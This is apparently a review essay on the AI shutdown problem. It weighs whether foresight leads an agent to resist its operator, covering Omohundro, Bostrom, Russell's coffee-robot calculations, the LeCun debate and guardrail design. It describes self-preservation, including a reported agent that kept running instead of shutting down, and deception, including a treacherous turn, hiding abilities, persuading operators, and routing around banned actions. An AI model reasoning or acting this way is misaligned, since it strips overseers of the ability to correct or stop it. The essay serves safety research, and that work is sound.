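# Foresight and the risk that an AI system turns against its operator: does limited understanding of the world protect us?

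## Foresight, goals and the operator: the terms of the argument

The shutdown problem is the problem of building an artificial agent that does its work well and still lets people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, which has three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. A machine that does nothing meets the first two, so the difficulty is combining them with competence.

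An AI system's operator is the person or organisation entitled to instruct, change or switch off the system. The worry is that a capable system would work against its operator, and its ability to predict could lead it to do so. If a system predicts the results of its actions, and gets more of what it aims at while it runs, it has a reason to keep running. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play once someone turns it off, so by its own goal it should try to stay on. He thinks the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, apart from odd ones such as turning oneself off.

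Researchers disagree about how much follows from this, partly because they apply each of the terms "agent", "goal" and "world model" to very different machines.

### Agents and goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A rock that blocks a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would, but not in order to stop it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the rock to motivate a test for agency, which is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider. They contrast it with a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right nine times in ten. If that fell to one time in ten and the mouse learned of the change, it would start going left.

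A final goal is an outcome that the agent ranks highly for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it seeks only because it helps with another goal. For example, getting to the airport is an instrumental goal for someone who goes there only to be in Oxford later (*Consequentialist cognition*, in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment). Final goals need not be sensible or resemble human ones. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on one island.

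### World models and foresight in three machines

A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict the next state of its surroundings from the current state and a possible action. It can leave out a great deal. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) gives the example of a mathematical model of the atmosphere that includes only what a weather forecast needs. Foresight is using a world model to compare the results of actions before taking one. In a standard engineering method that Zhu describes, the system runs candidate sequences of actions through its model and picks the one whose predicted end is closest to the goal. It then carries out only the first action, observes what happened and plans again.

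A thermostat acts without predicting anything. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives its rule in one line, which turns the heater on if the room is below 70°F and off otherwise. The state is the temperature and the actions are "on" and "off", but the rule doesn't include how fast the room warms. If someone swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler. They reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn by trial and error. The learned rule stops adapting once training ends, so by their test the agent is the training process. Their test is stricter than everyday usage, but it is a useful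 warning that a machine's behaviour can suit a goal very well even if the predicting happened elsewhere, or if nobody predicted anything and training simply kept what had worked.

A chess program, by contrast, has a lot of foresight. Its state is the position on the board, its actions are the legal moves, and its model (the rules of chess) gives the next position without error. The program searches through moves, replies and replies to the replies, then plays the move with the best expected outcome. But the model contains only the game, with no operator, computer or off switch. An operator reaching for the power cable doesn't change the board, so it doesn't affect which move the program chooses, even if the program searches fifty moves further ahead.

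This matters for Omohundro's example, because people who argue about it often have different machines in mind. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space that its designers set. On this view, extra computing power will never lead the program to a strategy outside that space. The post also grants that a chess player with a wider range of actions, such as a military drone taught to play chess, would find the strategies Omohundro describes. So the two sides agree on more than it seems, since Omohundro's conclusion holds for a robot whose predictions include its own off switch, while the objection holds for a program that predicts only what happens on the board. Searching deeper would not make Omohundro's conclusion apply to that program,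 which would need a model that covers more than the board.

A language-model agent is a large language model (a system trained to predict the next piece of text) connected to tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Its state is the text it has received, including instructions, messages and the results of earlier tool calls. Its actions are further text, some of which operates the tools. The predicted next state is harder to identify, because the system is trained to continue text and its designers need not build in a separate model of its surroundings. Zhu points out that the training text contains many descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so learning to continue it may also teach the system the consequences of actions.

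That implicit model can include the off switch, however good or bad the model is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, tested 15 models in scenarios where a simulated person hands an agent a decision about the agent itself. In one, a research assistant running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is due to stop for a security update. Through its tools, it finds out that stopping would erase it permanently and that probably nobody would notice if it kept running. The assistant announces that it will keep running in the background, and it never calls the shutdown tool. The shutdown, its consequence and the means of avoiding it are all within the agent's state and actions, whereas a chess program's state and actions include none of them. This does not establish that the model compared two futures and preferred one.

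### The argument in six premises

The argument that foresight sets a system against its operator can be written as follows:

1. The system predicts the results of the actions open to it.
2. It ranks those results and acts to get the ones that rank highest.
3. Results in which it keeps running, unchanged, rank above results in which it does not.
4. The operator can switch it off or change it.
5. The system has some means of preventing this.
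6. Nothing else that it values outweighs using those means.

If all six premises hold, the system acts to stop its operator from switching it off or changing it. Premises 4 and 5 are facts about the system's situation, and they affect its planning only if its predictions under premise 1 cover them. For example, premise 4 is true of every chess program on an ordinary computer, but no chess program takes it into account when planning.

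A small calculation shows how the premises depend on each other. Suppose a delivery robot makes one round a day and values a finished round at 10 and nothing else. Left running, it finishes nine rounds in ten, so a day is worth an average of 9 to it. Its operator switches it off before it can finish on three days in ten, which lowers the average to 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. If the robot can jam the switch without giving up anything it values, it gains an average of 2.7 a day by doing so.

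That gain disappears if a second robot would complete the round equally well. The first robot would then rank being switched off as no worse than staying on, and premise 3 fails. If the robot has no way to reach or influence the switch, premise 5 fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes both points in general terms. It compares the value of a policy of staying on with that of a policy of accepting interruption, and notes that staying on may well have the lower value, for instance when the task is complete or another system takes over. Even where staying on has the higher value, a system can resist only if it can take actions that affect the interruption.

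Premise 6 concerns the relative weight of the robot's values. A value that competes with staying on protects the operator only while it outweighs the gain from jamming the switch. If the robot counts defying its operator as a loss of 3, it no longer jams the switch, because jamming gains only 2.7. But if the value of a finished round rises from 10 to 12, jamming gains 3.24, so the robot jams the switch even though it still counts defiance as a loss of 3.

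Thorstad argues that the usual reasoning has a gap. It starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, and moves from "staying on would help with this goal" to "an agent with this goal will probably try to stay on". But an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and something that helps with one can be worse for its goals as a whole. He argues that the inference therefore fails without assumptions about which goals the agent has and how much each weighs. The delivery robot example supports his argument. It also shows that mentioning a competing goal is not enough to settle the matter in the operator's favour, because the outcome depends on how much that goal weighs.

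### Continuation as an end and as a means

Premise 3 can be true for two reasons. An agent might value its own continuation for its own sake, as people usually do, or only because it has to be running to achieve something else. Bostrom observes that designers can leave out the first kind of value entirely, and that an agent without it would still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, have an instrumental reason to survive. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, and more reason to make sure that some future system still has its present goals. This is why premise 3 includes the word "unchanged", and why an operator who wants to retrain a system can meet the same resistance as one who wants to switch it off.

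If an AI system pursues its own continuation only as a means to finishing a job, the operator can remove its reason to keep running by arranging a replacement or waiting until the job is finished. Neither step removes that reason if the system pursues continuation as an end in itself.

Training can also turn a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a person wants the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful for that goal, but an agent that treats them as rewarding in themselves collects a little reward for each one. It then has an incentive to stay on so that it can keep taking those steps.

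In experiments the two can look alike, so Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by behaviour. An agent shows it when it prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, for whatever reason. Agents cited their own fate in 37% of the episodes that fit this definition and the task in 30%.

The agent's stated reason may not be its real one, as the researchers acknowledge. Changing the scenarios gave better evidence. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, episodes in which it acted to preserve itself and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while those in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, the episodes in which it cited the task roughly halved, and the others did not change. We would expect this pattern if the agent sometimes sought to continue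 as an end in itself and sometimes as a means of completing the task. The pattern would also fit a model that had learned from human writing which worry belongs to which situation.

### Narrow models and inaccurate models

Saying that a system "doesn't understand the world" can mean that its world model is narrow (parts are missing) or inaccurate (parts are wrong). The chess program's model is extremely narrow but contains no errors.

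These situations differ for the operator. The delivery robot had a reason to jam the switch because there was a 30% chance of a shutdown. If its model is too narrow to include the switch, it can't take that chance into account and has no reason to interfere. If its model includes the switch but gets the chance wrong, the effect depends on the direction of the error. A robot that puts the chance at zero expects to gain nothing from jamming the switch. If it puts the chance at 90%, it expects to gain 8.1 instead of 2.7, which triples its incentive to interfere. An inaccurate model can also make the attempt fail, for example because the robot jams the wrong switch, but the robot has still tried to prevent a shutdown.

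In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) says that people probably need not worry about an AI resisting its off switch until it knows that the switch exists and that pressing it would keep the AI from achieving its other goals. He treats this knowledge as a special case of strategic awareness, which is an AI's understanding of its own situation, including the operator's power to stop it. A system could have this knowledge and still be very bad at driving a car or folding laundry.

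### Which premises the three positions dispute

People who think foresight is dangerous by default do not dispute any of the six premises for a sufficiently advanced system. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expects such tendencies to be "present unless explicitly counteracted".

People who think designers can control an AI system's goals dispute premises 3 and 6, because a designer who chooses what a system values can give little weight to its continuation, or more weight to its operator's instructions. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes the related argument that AI never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. This is a reason to doubt that a system would value its continuation as an end, but the system could still seek to continue as a means to its other goals.

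People who think narrow understanding protects us dispute premise 1, arguing that today's systems do not predict enough of the real world to include the operator and the switch in their plans. They can cite Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the founder of AMI Labs, who said in Seoul in October 2026 that language is easy for machines and the real world is hard, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*. LeCun left Meta to build world models that predict the results of actions, Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. If he succeeds, premise 1 will be harder to dispute because AI systems will predict more of the real world.

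## The case that foresight gives a system reason to resist its operator

At a workshop in 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro said that even a chess robot could do harm. Unless its designers were very careful, it would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, derives all of this from the goal of playing chess, without assuming that anyone has added aggression or a fear of death.

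### From Omohundro's drives to Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it, whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software. A game-playing robot that improves its own play benefits in every later game, but it could spoil those games if it accidentally altered its goal. So the robot has a reason to study how it works, make its goal explicit, and protect that goal from interference. This reasoning depends on foresight, because a robot that couldn't predict the later games would have no basis for preferring one change to another.

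*Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a page on Omohundro's website, calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. This function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. If someone tries to change the chess robot so that it also plays checkers, its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change, because it would spend less time on chess.

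Omohundro also expects advanced systems to become more consistent. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle and end up no better off. He argues that a system able to inspect itself would remove such inconsistencies and end up acting as if it maximised a utility function. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. The argument about the off switch holds either way, because an agent with some inconsistent preferences can still prefer a world with more chess to one with less.

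Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. Most people fill out their tax returns, he points out, and nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. They do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, covers five instrumental goals:

- staying in existence
- keeping the same final goals
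- reasoning better
- having better technology
- having more resources

A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise that these things would help it, so people who hold this view expect the problem to grow as systems improve.

They also don't expect intelligence to bring kindness. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He accepts that people might build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but thinks it would probably be technically easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi.

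*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, separates the claim that a generic AI design could end up with these drives from the claim that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the first claim. Thorstad's objection, that something useful for one goal may be bad for an agent's goals as a whole, applies to the second claim.

### Russell's coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the argument with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. In an article for Scientific American, he wrote that such a robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. He made the same point more formally in a public exchange with Yann LeCun and others, which a forum post reproduces as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. There he described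 a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions, the chance of each result and the rewards. In this model, the only reward is for coffee, a human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for getting coffee includes pressing the button.

In a milder version, suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 0.1 chance that the operator switches the robot off before it delivers. The robot can disable its off switch. The attempt always succeeds, but it takes time and effort worth 0.02.

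- If it carries on with the errand, it expects 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- If it disables the switch first, it expects 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

Disabling the switch is better by 0.08, so a robot that picks the action with the highest expected value will do it.

This calculation assigns value only to the coffee and the effort of disabling the switch, so the robot's whole incentive to stay on comes from the coffee. If the coffee were worth 0, carrying on would be worth 0 and disabling the switch would be worth −0.02, so the robot would leave the switch alone.

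Russell says that his result holds however small the chance of a shutdown is. This is true in his model because the robot loses nothing by pressing the button. In general, a robot gains by disabling the switch when the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the task is greater than what it loses by disabling it. If the coffee is worth 1 and disabling the switch loses the robot 0.02, a robot that faces a 1% chance of a shutdown does better to leave the switch alone. The neuroscientist Tony Zador makes a related objection in the exchange, that attacking people is risky for a robot because they may retaliate. Such losses can remove the incentive in a particular case, though a more valuable task would restore it.

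### What the robot has to know

Now suppose the robot's world model no longer includes the operator. The real operator is still in the kitchen and still switches the robot off one time in ten, but the robot predicts that carrying on will certainly bring the coffee. It values carrying on at 1 and disabling the switch at only 0.98, so it leaves the switch alone. Its goal hasn't changed, and it may be just as good at finding the kitchen and carrying a full cup.

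Deleting other facts has the same effect:

| What the robot's model includes | Carrying on looks worth | Disabling the switch looks worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, the effect of a shutdown and the effect of disabling the switch | 0.90 | 0.98 | Disables it |
| Everything except the operator | 1.00 | 0.98 | Leaves it alone |
| Everything except the fact that a shutdown stops the coffee | 1.00 | 0.98 | Leaves it alone |
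| Everything except the fact that disabling the switch prevents a shutdown | 0.90 | 0.88 | Leaves it alone |

The robot whose model doesn't include an operator is in the same position as the chess program that Responsible Intelligent Systems used to argue against Omohundro. People who think foresight is dangerous can accept that such a robot is safe to switch off, because their claim is about the robot in the first row.

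Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a threshold of foresight at which a system would resist its operator. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says a system would try to resist its off switch if it had "big-picture strategic awareness", which includes knowing about the switch, and could plan backwards from a goal across different subjects. A bee can make a hive and a beaver can make a dam, for example, but neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with honeycomb structure. To escape from a computer, a system might have to connect facts about memory chips, phones, networks and the people who watch them.

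Yudkowsky thinks a very rough grasp of the big picture might give a system a reason to resist its operator well before it understood phones or internet security. If so, its first attempts might be clumsy, which would give the operator a chance to notice. But designers would also need to solve the shutdown problem earlier than the system's general competence suggests.

Once the system can also model its programmers as people with beliefs and plans, it can predict that they will stop it if they learn certain facts. This gives it a reason to hide those facts. The coffee robot could then leave the switch alone and instead persuade the operator that there is no need to use it.

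Some of the language-model agents that Zhang and colleagues tested acted to avoid a shutdown, so the claim on Arbital's page that machine-learning systems were nowhere near resisting an off switch is now out of date.

Suppose the designers forbid the robot to touch the switch, but it can still lock the kitchen door to keep the operator away from the switch. Locking the door lowers the value of the robot's plan by 0.03, to 0.97, which is still higher than 0.9. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning that when designers rule out one way of reaching a result, a capable planner moves on to the next best. In a similar example from Omohundro, a system designed with a revulsion against changing its own code might build a second system to do the changed computations for it. Both examples depend on the designers leaving the incentive in place and blocking only some of the ways to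 act on it. LeCun's answer is to add safeguards to the objective itself.

### When staying on is a final goal

LeCun also pointed out, in the debate on instrumental convergence, that once the robot has brought the coffee, its reason for self-preservation disappears and you can turn it off. This fits the numbers, because after the delivery the robot has no more coffee to gain, so it would lose nothing by accepting a shutdown and would lose 0.02 by disabling the switch.

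Suppose the robot also places a value of 0.5 on still running at the end of the day. After it delivers the coffee, the operator has no more work for it and comes to switch it off. The robot gains nothing more by accepting the shutdown, but it gains 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 by disabling the switch, so it resists even though it has finished the job.

Even a robot that values only coffee might not stop when LeCun expects it to. Omohundro's chess robot always has another game to play, so it always has a reason to keep running. Bostrom adds that a task that seems to have an end can also go on. He imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep counting them and checking them against the specification, because there is always a small chance of a mistake.

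Suppose the operator is certain to switch the coffee robot off after the delivery. If the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that the cup spilled, and it could replace a spilled cup, staying on is worth 0.05, which is more than the 0.02 it loses by disabling the switch. If the chance of a spill is 1%, the robot accepts the shutdown. Bostrom's agent likewise keeps checking its work only while it has nothing better to do and the checks use few resources. A task with a clear end does reduce the incentive to resist, but how much depends on how certain the agent is that it has finished and how little it loses by resisting.

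### The treacherous turn

Suppose now that disabling the switch, which has always worked in this example, can fail, and that if it does, the operator notices and switches the robot off before it delivers anything. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. Carrying on is still worth 0.9, so the robot carries on. At 90%, the attempt is worth 0.88, and the robot still carries on. At 95%, it is worth 0.93, and the robot disables the switch.

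The robot's goal is the same in all three cases. An operator who tested it when its chance of resisting successfully was 10%, then 50%, then 90% would see perfect cooperation every time, as they would from a robot that would never resist. A robot with more foresight is more likely to behave this way, because it has a reason to wait when it predicts that resisting would fail. A robot that doesn't predict the failure will resist too early.

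In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a change in behaviour he calls the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and may cooperate better as it gets smarter, but once it is strong enough it acts on its own values without warning. The Alignment Forum entry *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons for the early cooperation. A weak agent gets more by trading with others than by trying to take what it wants, and it may want to look friendly while its operators can still shut it down or change its goals.

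Bostrom describes how good data could mislead people about AI safety. In his scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, and investigators blame the machines' poor judgement. Developers make the machines smarter, and the accidents become rarer. Everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer, which is true for accidents of this kind. Then a group builds a much more general system, tests it in a sealed environment, and releases it after it behaves well. Bostrom argues that greater intelligence makes a system safer only up to a point, beyond which it makes the system more dangerous.

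The early good behaviour may be genuine. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant and by making money, and it gets better at all three. Once it is intelligent enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Early tests could not have found a hidden plan, because the AI had not yet thought of one. Bostrom's earlier paper makes the same point about an AI that values only the decimals of pi. It may cooperate for as long as cooperation gives it the most decimals, but its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more from destroying humanity.

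An AI could also turn against its operator without trying to preserve itself. It might let its programmers terminate it if it predicts that they will build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that reassures them, so that they trust the successor more.

People who think foresight is dangerous conclude from this that good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence of how a strong one would behave. The coffee robot example gives this conclusion limited support. The robot's behaviour at a 50% chance of success doesn't indicate what it would do at 95%, but this is because the example assumes that the robot values only coffee. Good behaviour in a weak system can't show whether this assumption is true of that system.

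### Whether anything could count against the view

It's hard to see how anyone could test this view if a safe system and a dangerous one would both behave well. The legal scholar John Danaher raised this problem soon after Bostrom's book came out, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. He compares Bostrom's reasoning with a defence of belief in God. Some believers say that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against a good God, who may have reasons we can't understand. Bostrom similarly says that apparently kind behaviour is poor evidence that an AI is safe, because it may have plans we can't detect.

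Danaher notes that Bostrom's AI could also fail tests on purpose to hide how capable it is. He asks how we would then know that Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, a program that played a television quiz, wasn't already hiding its abilities and waiting to turn on us. He gives some reasons for each of two responses. One is that this suspicion is absurd, so we should drop or revise the idea of a treacherous turn. The other is that Bostrom is right, so we should be even more worried than he is and shut down AI research.

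Yudkowsky's threshold partly answers the question about Watson. A system has a reason to hide its abilities only if its model includes its operators, what they believe and what they might do to it. Engineers who know how a quiz program works and what they trained it on have good reason to think its model contains none of this. The answer is much weaker for a system trained on a large part of the internet, where people often discuss its operators and their methods.

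In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the theory held by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares is unfalsifiable in practice, because it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. A coworker's homemade cookies could be a plot to poison the office, they argue, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. Millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting against humanity.

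Barnett and colleagues also reject the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between the time before an AI could defeat us and the time after. They argue that most technologies improve in stages, so there should be a long middle period when AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others. Developers could find and fix problems during that period, as they say happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

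Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the signs have already started to appear. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists AI systems that, in laboratory settings, tried to blackmail their operators or escape from their servers. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and looks human, whereas the book's theory predicts alien motives. This answer is stronger against the book's claim about alien motives than against the off-switch argument, which applies to any agent with something left to do, however human its goals.

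A second supplement, *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, concedes that some of these systems may only have been imitating how people imagine an AI behaves. It adds that the signs may fade without the systems becoming safer, since a system that recognises a test may stop misbehaving where overseers can see it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that we need a better theory of how these systems work before we can interpret such signs. They compare AI companies with OceanGate. After a loud bang in 2022, the hull sensors on its submersible recorded a lasting change, but nobody treated it as an emergency, and the vessel imploded the next year, killing everyone aboard.

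The coffee robot example suggests that each side is partly right about the middle period. The robot's chance of resisting successfully can rise smoothly from 10% to 95% while its behaviour stays the same and then changes suddenly, so gradual progress doesn't guarantee gradual warning. But when the behaviour changes depends on what the robot loses by waiting. If it predicts a 95% chance that the operator will scrap it before it delivers the coffee, carrying on is worth only 0.05, while an attempt to resist with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.08, so the robot tries and usually fails. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes a similar case, in which an AI with a 10% chance of taking over tries anyway because it expects more powerful rivals later.

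So if the view is right, some systems that are too weak to win should still resist, some because they have little to lose and others because they overestimate their chances. It would count against the view if many agents with different goals knew about the switch, expected to get away with disabling it, stood to gain by doing so and still left it alone. Someone who holds the view could always say that the agents had recognised the test. How good that reply is depends on whether researchers can find out what the agents predicted without relying on how they behaved.

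## The case that designers can keep foresight safe by controlling goals

Russell's coffee robot resists its operator because its designers gave it nothing to value except coffee. Yann LeCun and Tony Zador think no competent designer would stop there. LeCun would still build an agent that plans, but he would control what it values, so that premise 3 or premise 6 of the argument fails. Yoshua Bengio would also keep foresight, but in a system that predicts the world well and has no goals of its own. Such a system would predict results without ranking them, so premise 2 would fail.

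### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. They think people expect intelligent machines to want power because our ancestors were often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain social dominance. Among other intelligent animals, orangutans mostly live alone, and female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the wish to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

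Russell could accept all of this, because his robot has no drive to dominate anyone. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he replied that he had put no emotions into his model and the robot pressed the button anyway. LeCun then used the orangutans to make a different argument, that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate? It may be because an animal that lives alone has little to gain from dominating others. The coffee robot's instrumental goal is exactly as strong as its gain from disabling the switch. That gain was only 0.08 in the example, but it grows with the value of the task.

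### Safeguards in the objective

LeCun's main answer is that designers can add safeguard terms to the objective. He says a car without brakes would kill people, but he sees no reason why designers would be stupid enough to leave them out. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the debate, agreed that a coffee robot should also have priorities, so that it understands that getting coffee doesn't justify killing anyone.

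In the coffee example, a small penalty for touching the switch is a sufficient safeguard. Any penalty above 0.08 outweighs what the robot gains by disabling the switch, so the robot leaves it alone and carries on with its errand.

Danger to the robot can also deter it from disabling its off switch. LeCun added to Zador's point about retaliation that even a very intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person. If a failed attempt to disable the switch ends the errand, the robot leaves the switch alone and continues the errand whenever the chance of failure is above 8%.

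The two deterrents behave differently when the coffee is worth more:

| Value of the coffee | Penalty needed for touching the switch | Chance of failure needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.08 | above 8% |
| 10 | above 0.98 | above 9.8% |
| 100 | above 9.98 | above 9.98% |

The penalty has to grow with the value of the task, so designers who rely on it need to know how much the robot's most valuable task could be worth. The chance of failure never has to be higher than 10%, because the operator would have switched the robot off with that probability anyway, and the robot loses the same coffee either way. But designers don't choose the chance of failure, unlike the penalty, and it falls as the robot gets better at resisting.

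LeCun would counter a very capable robot with a second machine built only to neutralise it. He says the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones, but he gave no evidence for this in the debate. Zador proposed similar "protector robots". Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying", and Bengio took this to mean armed robots that could also have the wrong values. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems. By the numbers above, the police machine would have to stop only about one attempt in ten, provided that the coffee robot predicted this, but designers would still have to get the police machine's objective right.

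LeCun doesn't expect designers to get everything right the first time. He points out that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. He wants a way to add terms to a machine's objective whenever it behaves badly, and he wants its handlers to be able to train part of that objective, much as parents teach children. He expects controlling machines to be much easier than controlling people or companies, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, while laws can only penalise bad behaviour.

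### Russell's replies

Richard Mallah, who took Russell's side, objected that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective. Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine.

In the earlier example, a penalty for touching the switch doesn't apply to locking the kitchen door to keep the operator out, which is still worth 0.97 to the robot, against 0.9 for carrying on. Designers could penalise the result instead, by taking 0.1 from any plan that leaves the operator unable to switch the robot off. This covers the locked door and many other tricks that nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover talking the operator out of using the switch, because the switch still works and the door is open. A robot that can do this reliably for an effort of 0.03 again expects 0.97. Zador's suggestion had a similar gap. He said that an all-powerful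 robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field round its off switch. Russell answered that this was also one of the things he was trying to prevent.

Russell also argued that companies already deploy wrong objectives. LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell took this as evidence that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in the company changing an objective that had bad side effects.

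The Facebook case supports both men, since the first objective was wrong and engineers replaced it. But it is weak evidence about systems with foresight. The program that ranked posts didn't predict what engineers would do to its objective, so it had no basis for acting to prevent the change.

Russell's other example was the fossil-fuel company, which he described as a machine for maximising profit. He said such companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and campaigned successfully against attempts to deal with it. This example is closer to the case in dispute, because the companies could predict attempts to correct them and had the means to resist. But companies are made of people with their own motives, so the example shows that foresight can be used to defeat correction, not that a machine would use it that way.

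LeCun's position is strongest if the only thing designers must get right at the start is that the system lets them change it. They could then fix the rest as problems appeared. That is a much smaller task than giving a complete account of human values. But if that first safeguard fails, they can't use later corrections to repair it. Bengio worried in 2019 that mistakes would become more harmful as AI systems gained power, and would leave less time to react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk.

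### Guardrails inside the planner

LeCun has since turned the idea of a safeguard term into a design he calls objective-driven AI. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He described the design more fully in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University (LeCun, 2026). The agent plans by running possible sequences of actions through a world model, much as in the engineering method that Zhu described. A task cost measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs measure how unsafe the intermediate steps are. The agent searches for the sequence that best completes the task within the guardrails.

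The system LeCun proposes plans long tasks at several levels, each with its own guardrails. In his example, someone in an office in New York wants to get to Paris. The upper level's plan includes going to the airport. That step becomes the lower level's task, and the lower level plans how to reach the street and find a taxi.

*World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes from a meeting at the Mila research institute in Montreal, records why LeCun thinks his design is safer than a language model. He argues that developers make a language model safe by further training, and that some prompt will always get round that training. He calls his own design "safe by construction" because its guardrails act during the search, whatever the user has typed.

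How safe this approach is depends on whether a guardrail is a penalty or a limit. If disabling the switch only adds a penalty, a valuable enough task outweighs it, as in the table. If the guardrail is a limit, the planner rejects every plan that crosses it, however much the coffee is worth. LeCun's slides use both ideas, describing guardrail "costs" and also actions "subject to" guardrails. But a strict limit needs a threshold for how much the robot may lower the operator's chance of reaching the switch in time. Carrying a cup across the kitchen might lower that chance slightly, so a robot that could never lower it would hardly be able to move.

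A guardrail that works well for a weak planner can also fail for a strong one, even at the same error rate, because a planner that considers more plans is more likely to find one that the guardrail wrongly passes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one forbidden plan in a thousand, and the planner considers 10,000 ways of avoiding a shutdown, all worth more than carrying on. About ten will pass, and the planner will choose one of them. If a weaker planner considers only five such plans, probably none will pass.

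Early robot results don't settle whether designers can keep foresight safe by controlling goals. At the Mila workshop, Mahmoud Assran described a robot arm that picks up and places objects using a world model, which his team trained on over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data. The system looks for actions whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal. This tests the planner and the task objective, but defeating a guardrail would not have helped the arm complete its task. At the same workshop, Shuran Song, who trains robots inside world models, reported a harmless case of a wrong objective. Her team gave separate rewards for picking up, lifting and placing an object, and the robot got stuck at picking up.

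### A predictor without aims

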